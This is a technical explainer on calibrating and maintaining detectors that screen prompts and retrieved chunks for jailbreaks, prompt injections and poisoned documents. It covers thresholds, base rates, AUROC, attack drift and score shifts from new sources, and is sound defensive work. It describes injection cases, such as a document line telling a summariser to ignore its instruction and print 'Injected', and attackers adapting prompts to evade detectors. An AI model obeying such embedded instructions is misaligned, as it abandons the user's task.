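# Keeping adversarial detectors valid: stale validation sets and threshold re-evaluation when data sources or retrieval indices change

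## How a detector turns scores into decisions

An adversarial detector is a model or rule that scores how likely an input is to be an attack before the input reaches a language model. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores at or above it. Chat services run detectors on users' prompts. Applications that feed a model web pages, emails or company files run them on that text too, because an outsider may have written some of it. Detectors are easy to adopt because, as Liu (2026) points out in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, they need no change to the model they protect.

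Operators choose the threshold using a validation set of labelled examples, made up of a benign calibration set and an attack set. Traffic changes after these examples are collected, so a threshold that suited the old inputs can start to flag too much or too little without any error message.

Three kinds of attack matter here. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in the input, often inside a document, to divert the model from its task. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summarising bot that receives the Declaration of Independence with an extra line at the end, telling it to ignore its instruction and print "Injected." That request is harmless in itself, which is how an injection can differ from a jailbreak. A poisoned document is one that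 an attacker plants in a corpus so that the system retrieves it and gives a corrupted answer.

### An assistant with a retrieval index

Some assistants answer employees' questions from a company's documents. *CleanBase* (2026), a study of malicious documents in such systems, divides each system into a knowledge database, a retriever and a language model. To build the database, software cuts each document into chunks, passages of perhaps a hundred or two hundred words. An encoder model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The retrieval index stores these embeddings. When someone asks a question, the encoder embeds it too, and the index returns the k chunks whose embeddings are closest. These chunks go into the context, the text that the language model reads before it answers. *CleanBase* uses k = 5.

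Each step has settings that someone can change later. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), another study of poisoned corpora, encodes passages at 128 tokens (word pieces) in its main experiments and at 512 in a control, and measures closeness in two ways. Other retrievers match words instead of comparing embeddings.

The detector sits between the search and the context and screens every chunk the search returns. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for whole pages. It works down the hundred top-ranked candidates for a question, skips any page whose score exceeds the threshold and stops once it has accepted ten. With a word-matching retriever, the share of test cases in which a crafted page reached the context fell from 94% to 16%. This test favoured the detector, because the crafted pages belonged to four types that the developers had already used in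 building it, and no attacker adapted to it.

### Scores, thresholds and rates

The score in SearchInject runs from 0 to 1 and combines a page's relevance to the question with signs of search manipulation and of embedded instructions. Zhou and colleagues do not guarantee that the score can be read as a probability, and their threshold of 0.973853 is meaningful only within their own system.

What a threshold does mean shows up in two rates. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags (papers also write "true-positive rate" or "recall"), and the miss rate is one minus that. Each threshold yields one pair of false-positive rate and detection rate, its operating point. Jacob and colleagues measured three operating points for PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, on their own benchmark:

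| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.91% | 22.82% |
| 0.999 | 1.80% | 17.02% |
| 0.99988 | 1.03% | 12.81% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Almost all the useful adjustment here happens between 0.999 and 1, so the default of 0.5 is one operating point among many.

### How benign examples fix the threshold

The usual rule starts from the false-positive rate that the operator is willing to accept, written α. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, state it as a formula:

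threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of the benign calibration set

If α is 1% and the calibration set holds 1,000 benign chunks, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, because ten chunks, or 1%, score at or above it. Tehabsim and colleagues flag only scores strictly above the threshold, which makes a difference when several inputs tie at it. On new chunks of the same kind, the detector will flag about 1%, with a sampling error that depends on the size of the calibration set. Zhou and colleagues aimed for at most 0.5% and got 0.498% on their calibration data, but 0.59% to 0.65% on test data, depending on the retriever. They could not tell how much of that gap was due to chance and how much to a real difference between the two sets of pages.

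The formula doesn't use attack examples, so adding five thousand new attacks to the validation set leaves the threshold unchanged. The attack examples only show what that threshold catches. Zhou and colleagues describe their rule as choosing the threshold that catches the most crafted pages while keeping false alarms under the cap. The two rules are equivalent because the lowest threshold that respects the cap always catches the most.

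Other rules use attack examples to set the threshold. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, chose the threshold with the best macro-F1 on validation data, which is the average of the F1 scores for the benign and attack classes. Their validation split held 108 attacks and 41 benign prompts. A threshold chosen this way depends on which attacks are in the set and how many there are, and few deployments see more attacks than ordinary requests.

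Under the quantile rule, either half of a validation set can go stale without the other. If the benign half no longer resembles the traffic, the threshold is wrong and the real false-positive rate is no longer α. If the attack half is out of date, the false-positive rate is still α, but the recorded detection rate was measured on attacks that people may have stopped using. An outdated attack set is easier to overlook because users complain about false alarms, while missed attacks mostly go unnoticed.

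Published detection rates can overstate how well a detector will perform in deployment. Liu set each detector's 1% threshold on the same benign examples used in the evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors. Jacob and colleagues did the same and later wrote that they should have used the validation split. A deployed system can't do this because it has to set its threshold before the traffic arrives.

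### Rare attacks and the price of false alarms

Suppose the company's detector screens 1,000,000 chunks a day, and 1 in 10,000 is an attack. That makes 100 attacks and 999,900 benign chunks. With a detection rate of 90% the detector catches 90 attacks, whatever the false-positive rate. The false alarms are another matter:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
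|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the share of attacks in the traffic, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, this share depends mostly on f, and even a perfect detection rate would raise the top row only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

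Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer networks. He imagined an installation with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduced that share only to 58%. He expected staff who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that it was still unclear in the field what counts as a low false alarm rate.

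In practice, the detection rate falls along with the false-positive rate, although the table holds it at 90%. The best detector that Jacob and colleagues trained caught 94.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and 65.3% at 0.1%. In the running case, that means about 95 catches a day with 10,000 false alarms, or about 65 with 1,000. The stricter setting lets about 30 more attacks a day into the context, and somebody has to decide whether 9,000 fewer false alarms are worth that.

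How much false alarms matter depends largely on what happens to a flagged chunk. If the assistant retrieves five chunks per question and false alarms fall independently, a 1% rate per chunk affects almost 5% of questions. In Liu's setting, a flagged tool output (the text that a tool returns to an AI agent) stops the user's whole task, and one detector that flagged 30% of harmless outputs would have stopped 69% of tasks. SearchInject refills the list from further down, so a false alarm there replaces only one page out of ten. On clean data, the standard measure of ranking quality used by Zhou and colleagues dropped by at most 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The base-rate argument is strongest where a person reads the alarms or where a flag stops the answer.

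### Why AUROC cannot certify a threshold

Papers often summarize a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The calculation doesn't use a threshold. Adding 0.2 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it may greatly change the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold.

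A detector with a high AUROC can also be useless at its chosen threshold. If every attack in a family (a group built by the same technique) scores higher than exactly 94% of benign inputs, the AUROC for that family is 0.94. But a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate exceeds the scores of 95% of benign inputs, so the detector catches none of those attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that reads a language model's internal activations, on SAA jailbreaks, which add a suffix to a harmful request. With Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918, but MTK caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a nominal 5% false-positive rate. With Llama-2, it caught 11.4% at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%, because the attacks it had missed scored just below the first threshold.

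A detector with a higher AUROC can also catch fewer attacks at a given false-positive rate. On the benchmark of Jacob and colleagues, PromptGuard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 12.8% of attacks and InjecGuard caught 20.4%. AUROC is still useful for judging how well a detector separates attacks from benign text overall, but an operator who wants to know whether the deployed threshold works has to measure the true-positive and false-positive rates at that threshold.

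### Four things that can change

With the threshold left alone, four different changes can upset a working detector, and each of them disturbs different numbers.

| What changes | False-positive rate | Detection and miss rates | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign inputs | moves | usually stay | moves |
| Attacks | stays | move | moves |
| The scoring | moves | move | moves |
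| Share of attacks in the traffic | stays | stay | moves |

Benign inputs change when the company connects a new source, such as a ticketing system, to the index. Liu ran ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, at its default threshold on different kinds of harmless text. It flagged 0.5% of web pages, 1.2% of emails and 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. An injection sits inside ordinary text, so if that text changes, the chunk that carries the attack changes too, and its score may shift. This is why the table includes the word "usually".

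The false-positive rate doesn't show when attackers switch technique, because it is measured only on benign traffic. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, MTK used one threshold and the same benign traffic throughout, but caught 93.6% of prompts in the AutoDAN family and 3.4% of harmful requests in Zulu.

A detector's scoring changes when someone retrains it or when its supplier updates it. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its content-scoring service, warns that the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time". A score can also depend on other parts of the system. In SearchInject, the retriever's relevance value feeds into the score, so a new retriever can change a page's score even when the page and the detector stay the same.

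A change in the share of attacks doesn't affect the true-positive and false-positive rates or the AUROC, but it changes the fraction of alarms that are real attacks. If attacks in the running example become ten times as common, the detector catches 900 a day instead of 90 and misses 100 instead of 10. At a 1% false-positive rate, the total number of alarms rises from about 10,090 to about 10,890. The total would be almost the same if the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.08% with no extra attacks. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to label a sample of the flagged chunks.

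## Why attacks outrun a fixed validation set

A detection rate can go out of date even if the detector, threshold and documents stay the same. It reflects the attacks in use when the attack set was collected, and attackers have several reasons to change their methods later.

### Why attackers change what they send

Old jailbreaks stop working because model developers collect the ones they know about and train their models to refuse them. Users who still want a forbidden answer then look for new prompts that get through. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle among chatbot users in 2023. The new prompts make a detector's attack set stale, even if the users don't know the detector exists.

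Jailbreaks also become more or less common as people share them on forums, and this can change a detection rate even when no new attacks appear. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks from family A and 60% from family B. It catches about 95% overall when A makes up 90% of the attacks and B the rest, but only about 80% when the two are equally common.

Some attackers adapt to the detector. Anyone who can submit a prompt and see whether the service blocks it can keep changing the wording until the prompt gets through, and will probably reuse the version that worked. Over time, the detector receives more of the attacks it misses.

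Attacks have also moved from prompts into documents and tool outputs, because applications now feed models much more outside text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists 36 prompt-injection attacks, 3 from 2023, 12 from 2024 and 21 since then, and divides each into stages, as analysts do with malware. None of the 2023 attacks had four or more stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since. Eight of the latest 21 spread from the first system they entered to others, but none of the 2023 attacks did. These numbers are small and cover only documented attacks, but an attack set made of standalone prompts from 2023 contains nothing like these later attacks.

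### Ten months of jailbreaks

Most jailbreak datasets have no dates, so they can't show change over time. Piet and colleagues built a dated set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, which collects them from Discord, Reddit and similar sites, after a lot of relabelling by hand. The other roughly 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them.

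The dataset contains only universal jailbreaks, which are reusable texts that work with any harmful request. JailbreakChat supplied just 76, so Piet and colleagues drew ten a day and added a different harmful request to each to get 3,000 attacks.

Chatbot providers don't release the traffic that would show how often people used each jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues simulated it from the votes in 188 archived copies of the website. Each simulated attack is equally likely to imitate a novice or an experienced user. Novices choose jailbreaks in proportion to their net votes, and experienced users choose in proportion to the votes each is currently gaining. If an old jailbreak has 900 votes and gains 5 a day, and a new one has 100 votes and gains 20, novices pick the old one 90% of the time and experienced users 20%, so it makes up about 55% of that day's attacks.

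Piet and colleagues then trained a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model as a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Its scores for jailbreaks fell gradually over that time.

How much the miss rate rises depends on the detector's threshold. In the last month, the same detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but 2.5% at 1%. Many of the jailbreaks it had begun to miss still scored fairly close to the threshold, so an operator with a looser threshold would have noticed less drift.

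The 5.5% figure is also imprecise, because Piet and colleagues ran the separate last-month test just once. When they repeated the training ten times with different random seeds, the detection rate over the whole period was 95.8%, give or take 2 points. The rise is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but 5.5% could easily have been 4% or 7%.

More importantly, this result probably understates the drift an operator would see with attackers who respond to being blocked. It covers only jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and used in a single message, not attacks that build up over a conversation or that software generates. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Most of the dataset repeats the same 76 texts, and the detector could have seen many of them in its first month if they were already popular. The chatbots and their users are from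 2023, which is another reason for caution in applying the result today.

### How fast attacks changed in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures measure other things, and they disagree about the speed of change because they look at different attackers.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking research, counts 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defences in work from 2022 to August 2026, or about two new attacks a month. The count covers published attacks, many of which may never have reached a deployed system.

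A security company's records suggest a faster pace. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor Technologies updates the detector it sells. Its staff used to handle three or four new threats a month, spending a few days to a couple of weeks on each. A largely automated system took over in April 2026, and in two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff help. It took 16 to 24 hours to adapt the detector to a new threat. Fifteen in two months is about twice the old pace, though the number a company handles depends partly on how many it has time for. Two of the eight co-authors work at Sangfor, and the company decides what counts as a new threat.

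Some of those threats involved no new technique. Of the six that Ming and colleagues describe in detail, three are new ways to disguise a harmful request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese. The other three are new subjects in ordinary wording, such as requests for help with gambling. For these, the operator's idea of what the detector should stop had changed. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes. That assumption fails once a company forbids a new subject, and some examples in the benign calibration set may then need to move to the attack set.

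On the public web, attacks seem to change much more slowly. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 known phrasings of injected instructions. Together with results from two services that scan the internet, this gave them about 15,400 confirmed injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of these, and the most common told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues then looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive:

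| Time before October 2025 | Archived pages that already had an injection |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 65.8% |

The table covers the earlier history of only those pages that still had an injection in October, so it leaves out any injections that appeared and disappeared before then. Injections look less stable when pages are followed forwards. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages in January 2026, about 34% of the injections that had been in ordinary page elements were gone, though some sites may just have shown their automated browser a different page.

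Google reported similar scans in a security blog post in April 2026. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most were crude, and Google saw little use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. A rise in numbers alone doesn't change the detection rate, so an attack set built from these pages might stay accurate for months.

Both scans searched for known wording, so neither could have found a new kind of injection. Google says its method may miss uncommon ones. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem that can be solved once. The right refresh interval depends on whose attacks the detector faces, so an operator can't take one directly from any of these studies. A web search assistant reads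 pages that have carried the same line for a year, while a chat service with determined users may face several new techniques a month.

### One threshold, several kinds of attack

The speed of change matters less if a detector also catches attacks that its validation set lacks. Biswas (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong* on three released detectors: ProtectAI v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the 399 benign prompts of one benchmark, then kept it fixed for five test sets, which Biswas calls shifts.

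One of the five is the original benchmark, which contains direct injections typed as prompts. Another contains only harmless prompts with suspicious words in them, so it has no miss rate. The other four give these miss rates:

| Attacks in the test | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, from the original benchmark | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
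| Jailbreak prompts | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams and misinformation inserted into documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that change the model's task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The miss rates range from 1% to 97%, so an operator would learn very little from a single detection rate. The change in attacks doesn't account for all of the misses, because the detectors already missed more than half of the direct injections on the benchmark used to set their thresholds. All three did better on jailbreaks, which Biswas attributes to the similarity between those attacks and the detectors' training data. An attack can be new to the validation set but familiar to the detector, or the reverse.

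Measuring how different the new attacks look doesn't help much either. Biswas trained a classifier to tell the original attacks from those in each of the other sets, and it separated them almost perfectly every time, even for the jailbreaks, which the detectors mostly caught. A large difference shows that the attacks have changed, but finding out whether the detector misses them still requires labelled examples.

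All three detectors did worst on instructions that change the model's task, such as telling it to answer in emoji or in another language. The wording of these instructions is harmless. When Biswas gave them to ProtectAI v2 on their own, the average score was 0.523, but inside a document it fell to 0.070. Coherent, ordinary text around the instruction lowered the score, while meaningless filler of the same length didn't, so the extra length wasn't the cause. A validation set of bare prompts would overstate how well this detector screens retrieved chunks, even if it contained the same instructions.

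Changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed ProtectAI v2. At its frozen threshold, it also flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents. To bring that rate down to 1%, Biswas had to raise the threshold to the top of the scale, where the detector missed 98% to 99% of the attacks in documents. On task-changing instructions, its AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing.

Biswas found a different failure when using a general language model as a detector by asking it whether a text contained an injection. At its frozen threshold, the model missed 80.5% of the task-changing instructions, although its AUROC was 0.909. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so there was room to lower the threshold. The two detectors have similar miss rates, and only the false-positive rate and AUROC show that a new threshold could help this one.

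Many of the missed attacks worked. Biswas ran the document injections against two small Qwen models, and about 41% to 43% succeeded. For ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2, the attacks the detector missed succeeded about as often as those it caught.

The study is limited because all the injections in documents come from one dataset, and each sits at the end of its document. The documents are also short, with a median of 19 tokens including the injection, whereas the chunks in a company's index may be a hundred words or longer. Only 60 attacks belong to the scam and misinformation group, so the 21.7% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 has a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 33%.

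### How low the missed attacks score

Biswas also asked how far below the threshold the missed attacks fall. The measure, which Biswas calls severity, treats the score p as the detector's estimated probability that an input is an attack:

severity = the average of (1 − p) over all missed attacks

If a detector misses three attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, its severity is 0.998. A severity near 1 means that the detector scored the missed attacks as almost certainly benign. In every test with at least ten misses, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00, whatever the miss rate.

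This result follows partly from how severity is defined. A missed attack always scores below the threshold t, so severity can't be less than 1 − t. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 has a threshold of 0.004, so its severity must exceed 0.996 even if every missed attack scores just under the threshold. Biswas acknowledges this and reports the scores themselves. The missed attacks scored 0.001 to 0.007 on average, 2 to 30 times below the threshold in force. Some operators send inputs with middling scores to a person for review, but that wouldn't have caught these attacks because their scores look like those of ordinary text.

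Severity is measured only on attacks, and Biswas argues that the more common measure, calibration error, can hide the problem. Calibration error measures how far a detector's scores are from being usable as probabilities. To calculate it, an analyst sorts inputs into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its inputs that are attacks. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin. The pooled version is calculated on attacks and benign inputs together.

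For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on scams and misinformation in documents, the pooled error was 0.062, which looks good. On the attacks alone it was 0.907, which means that they scored about 0.09 on average when the right answer was 1. The test had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents. Attacks were such a small part of the total that their errors could add only about this much to the pooled figure:

60 × 0.907 / 838 ≈ 0.065

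With ten times as many benign documents, the attacks could add only about 0.007 to the pooled error. In the company's traffic, where 1 chunk in 10,000 is an attack, they could add at most 0.0001. Biswas proves that, in general, m attacks with scores near zero contribute at most m/N to the pooled error over N inputs. The detector therefore looks better as attacks become rarer, even if it gives every attack a score of zero.

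The error of 0.907 on attacks measures calibration, not the miss rate. This detector caught 78% of the same attacks because its threshold was so low that a score of 0.01 triggered an alarm. It also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents, and at a 1% false-positive rate on those documents it would have missed 68% of the attacks. Calibration matters to an operator who reads the scores as probabilities, but the miss rate for each attack family is more useful to someone who only uses a threshold.

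### Drift, novelty and adaptation

Attacks can change in three ways, though operators often call all of them "drift". In gradual drift, familiar techniques become more or less common and their wording changes a little at a time. In abrupt novelty, a technique appears that is unlike anything in the attack set. In deliberate adaptation, attackers change an attack because the detector stopped it. Refreshing the attack set helps in all three cases, but to very different degrees.

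It works best for gradual drift. If the new examples are a fair sample of recent attacks, they give a detection rate for the current mix. Keeping results for each family lets the operator recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix changes, as in the example of families A and B.

A breakdown by family can also reveal problems that the overall figures don't show. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on malware, where dated samples are easier to get. A detector trained on three months of files caught 96.2% of malware in the last two months of a 14-month dataset, and its AUROC never fell below 0.9986. But malware from families it had never seen grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples. Depending on the month, the detector caught 70% to 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families.

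A fair sample of recent attacks is hard to get because the easiest ones to collect are those the detector flagged. On a set made only from those, the detection rate will be 100% at the current threshold.

Weekly retraining kept Piet and colleagues' best detector up to date with the gradual changes in jailbreaks during 2023, but gave it little protection against new techniques. The detector caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in their dataset at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They also tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two attack families that were not in the dataset and that use software to generate the jailbreak text. Of the new attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN.

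A refreshed validation set can't contain an attack technique that nobody has noticed yet. The operator can roughly estimate the risk by testing the detector on attack families that appeared after its training data ended, but the next technique may differ more from those in the training data than these families did.

Another approach is to watch for attacks that resemble nothing in the validation set. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares a stream of attack prompts with every known attack method, using the internal activations of the model under attack. It calculates how unusual each prompt would be if each method had produced it. It averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching method fits badly three times in a row. A switch from one known method to another should not trigger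 the alarm, because it only changes the mix of known methods.

The monitor detected 46% of the unseen methods. A version that used the whole history of the stream detected 65%, but old prompts could still affect its decisions after a switch. Both versions received a stream that consisted entirely of attacks, whereas in the company's traffic someone would first have to find those attacks among a million ordinary chunks.

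A detector's success against a fixed attack set is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who adapts to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past 12 published defences by adapting to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Keeping up with drift doesn't solve this. In malware detection, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that regular updates with new samples helped a detector handle drift but did little to stop an attacker who was working against it.

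A refreshed set can include attacks that people adapted to last month's detector, and testing on it will show whether those still get through, but not what the same people would find after the operator changes the threshold or retrains the detector. The detection rate on any fixed set is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the rate against attackers who are trying to evade the detector. To get a better estimate, the operator needs people to attack the current detector. If they fail, the operator should record how long they tried and how many attempts they made.

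## How new sources and rebuilt indices shift a detector's scores

A change in a company's own documents can suddenly raise a detector's false-positive rate, while a new attack technique does not affect it. Suppose the company connects its ticketing system to the assistant, then rebuilds the retrieval index with longer chunks and a newer embedding model. The detector and its threshold haven't changed, but the detector now receives different chunks and may score text from the existing documents differently.

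Detectors that read only the text of one chunk give that chunk the same score whichever index it came from. ProtectAI v2 works this way, and so does a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Detectors that also use embeddings, or that compare the chunks in a search result with one another, can give an unchanged chunk a new score when the index changes.

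| What changes | Detector that reads only text | Detector that uses embeddings or the whole search result |
|---|---|---|
| Source | New chunks may score differently, old ones keep their scores | Old chunks can change score too, because new ones appear beside them |
| Chunk length | Every chunk is a new text, so any score can change | The same, and the embeddings change as well |
| Top-k or search setting | Scores stay, but different chunks arrive | Scores that depend on the other results change |
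| Embedding model | Scores stay, but different chunks arrive | Scores change, unless the detector has an embedding model of its own |

A detector's false-positive rate can change even if it scores each chunk the same as before. The rate is an average over the benign chunks that arrive, so it can change whenever the mix of those chunks does.

### What a new source does to benign scores

A new source can score higher than the old ones because of its language or style. GPT-2, an early language model that many perplexity filters use, learned mostly from English. It predicts German poorly, so a filter built on it would give high scores to harmless German tickets. Log excerpts and part numbers can cause the same problem. Injection detectors learn to recognise instructions, and support tickets contain many of them ("restart the server", "disregard my last message"). Liu's tests of ProtectAI v2 on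 web pages and tool outputs showed how far apart the scores of two harmless sources can be.

The subject of a text also affects a detector's scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes detectors that screen prompts to Google's Gemini for requests to help with cyberattacks. The selected probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the detector, the rates were 0.3% and 14.1%. A company that connects its security team's documents to the index should expect its false positive rate to rise too.

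How much a shift matters depends on how strict the threshold is. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve, and those from the new source are one standard deviation higher on average:

| False-positive rate on the old source | False-positive rate on the new source |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |

The rate grows by a factor of about 5 in the top row and 18 in the bottom row. These numbers are a rough guide because real scores rarely follow a bell curve, but a small shift is a greater risk for an operator with a strict threshold.

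The overall rate also depends on how much of the traffic the new source supplies. If a share w of the benign chunks comes from it:

overall false-positive rate = (1 − w) × old rate + w × new rate

If tickets make up 10% of the chunks and have a false-alarm rate of 9%, compared with 1% for the other chunks, the overall rate is 1.8%. In the running example, false alarms rise from about 10,000 to 18,000 a day, and half of them come from tickets. Some users fare much worse than the overall rate. When all five chunks for a question come from tickets, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than a third, assuming false alarms are independent.

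### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this kind of shift on chatbot prompts. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied those thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts. They tested five detectors on four language models, and the table gives each detector's lowest and highest false-positive rates across the models.

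| Detector | What it examines | False-positive rate on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | Activations, compared with a reference set | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| GradSafe | Gradients, compared with safe and unsafe examples | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | Activations | 2.6% to 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | Text | 12.2% to 17.4% |

Because each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could push the true rate up to about 9%. Most of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded that. Tehabsim and colleagues also checked MTK on other Dolly prompts with Llama-2, and its rate stayed close to 5%, so the threshold worked until the source changed.

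When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small sets of ToxicChat prompts, its false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the small size of the Dolly set doesn't explain the gap. They repeated the test on WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations had false-positive rates above 5%. Removing the WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little, so a few mislabelled attacks don't explain the high rates.

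Part of the cause is that MTK and the linear probe were built using Dolly prompts. MTK scores each prompt against a reference set of 1,600 prompts, including 300 from Dolly, and the probe was trained on the same set. Other Dolly prompts therefore scored unusually low, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. An operator could make the same mistake by calibrating on a public dataset that the detector's supplier used for training. But this overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity filter has no reference set and still flagged at least 12.2% of the ToxicChat prompts.

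Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not exactly. With its threshold set on ToxicChat, MTK flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of new ToxicChat prompts, but it caught fewer attacks. A benign calibration set from a similar source is therefore much better than one chosen for convenience, even if it isn't a perfect match.

### The same filters on four corpora

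Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested ten defences on retrieved documents, which is closer to the company's situation. They used four corpora of about 21,000 to 34,000 documents each, covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law. For each question, the retriever returned ten candidates, some of them poisoned, and each defence decided which to remove. Each corpus had 20 questions for calibration and 40 others for testing.

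Four of the defences show how much depends on the way a threshold is set. TrustRAG looks for groups of retrieved documents that are suspiciously alike, and its cut-offs are the same for every corpus. Kumar and Sahaym refitted the other three on clean documents from each corpus:

- The perplexity filter aims for a false-positive rate of 1%.
- RAGuard, which compares the perplexity of a document's two halves and checks its similarity to the question, aims for at most 10%.
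- DRS, which flags embeddings that stray in directions where clean ones hardly vary, aims for 1%.

Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate:

| Defence | General | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, fixed | 14.9% / 0% | 1.4% / 0% | 66.5% / 0.9% | 14.7% / 0.4% |
| Perplexity, refitted | 0.5% / 100% | 0% / 6.2% | 0.5% / 100% | 0% / 55.1% |
| RAGuard, refitted | 6.5% / 19.1% | 11.5% / 0% | 10.4% / 14.6% | 10.8% / 7.8% |
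| DRS, refitted | 15.4% / 85.4% | 3.5% / 70.0% | 9.4% / 83.3% | 12.8% / 81.6% |

TrustRAG looks excellent on medical text, but on financial text it removes two-thirds of the clean documents. A likely reason is that financial reports repeat the same phrases and table layouts, so harmless documents resemble one another. A simpler filter that searches for near-duplicates flagged 15.0% of clean financial documents and at most 0.5% in the other corpora, which supports this explanation. An operator who had tested TrustRAG only on medical abstracts would not have seen the problem.

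Refitting kept RAGuard's false-positive rate between 6.5% and 11.5% and the perplexity filter's below 1%. The filter's miss rate still ranged from 6.2% on medical text to 100% on financial text, and it stayed at 100% on financial text even when the threshold was loosened to allow a 5% false-positive rate. The filter's threshold depends on how predictable the clean text is, and financial documents contain many figures that a language model can't predict, so fluent poisoned text doesn't stand out. A new source can therefore ruin detection even when the threshold has been reset and the false-positive rate is acceptable.

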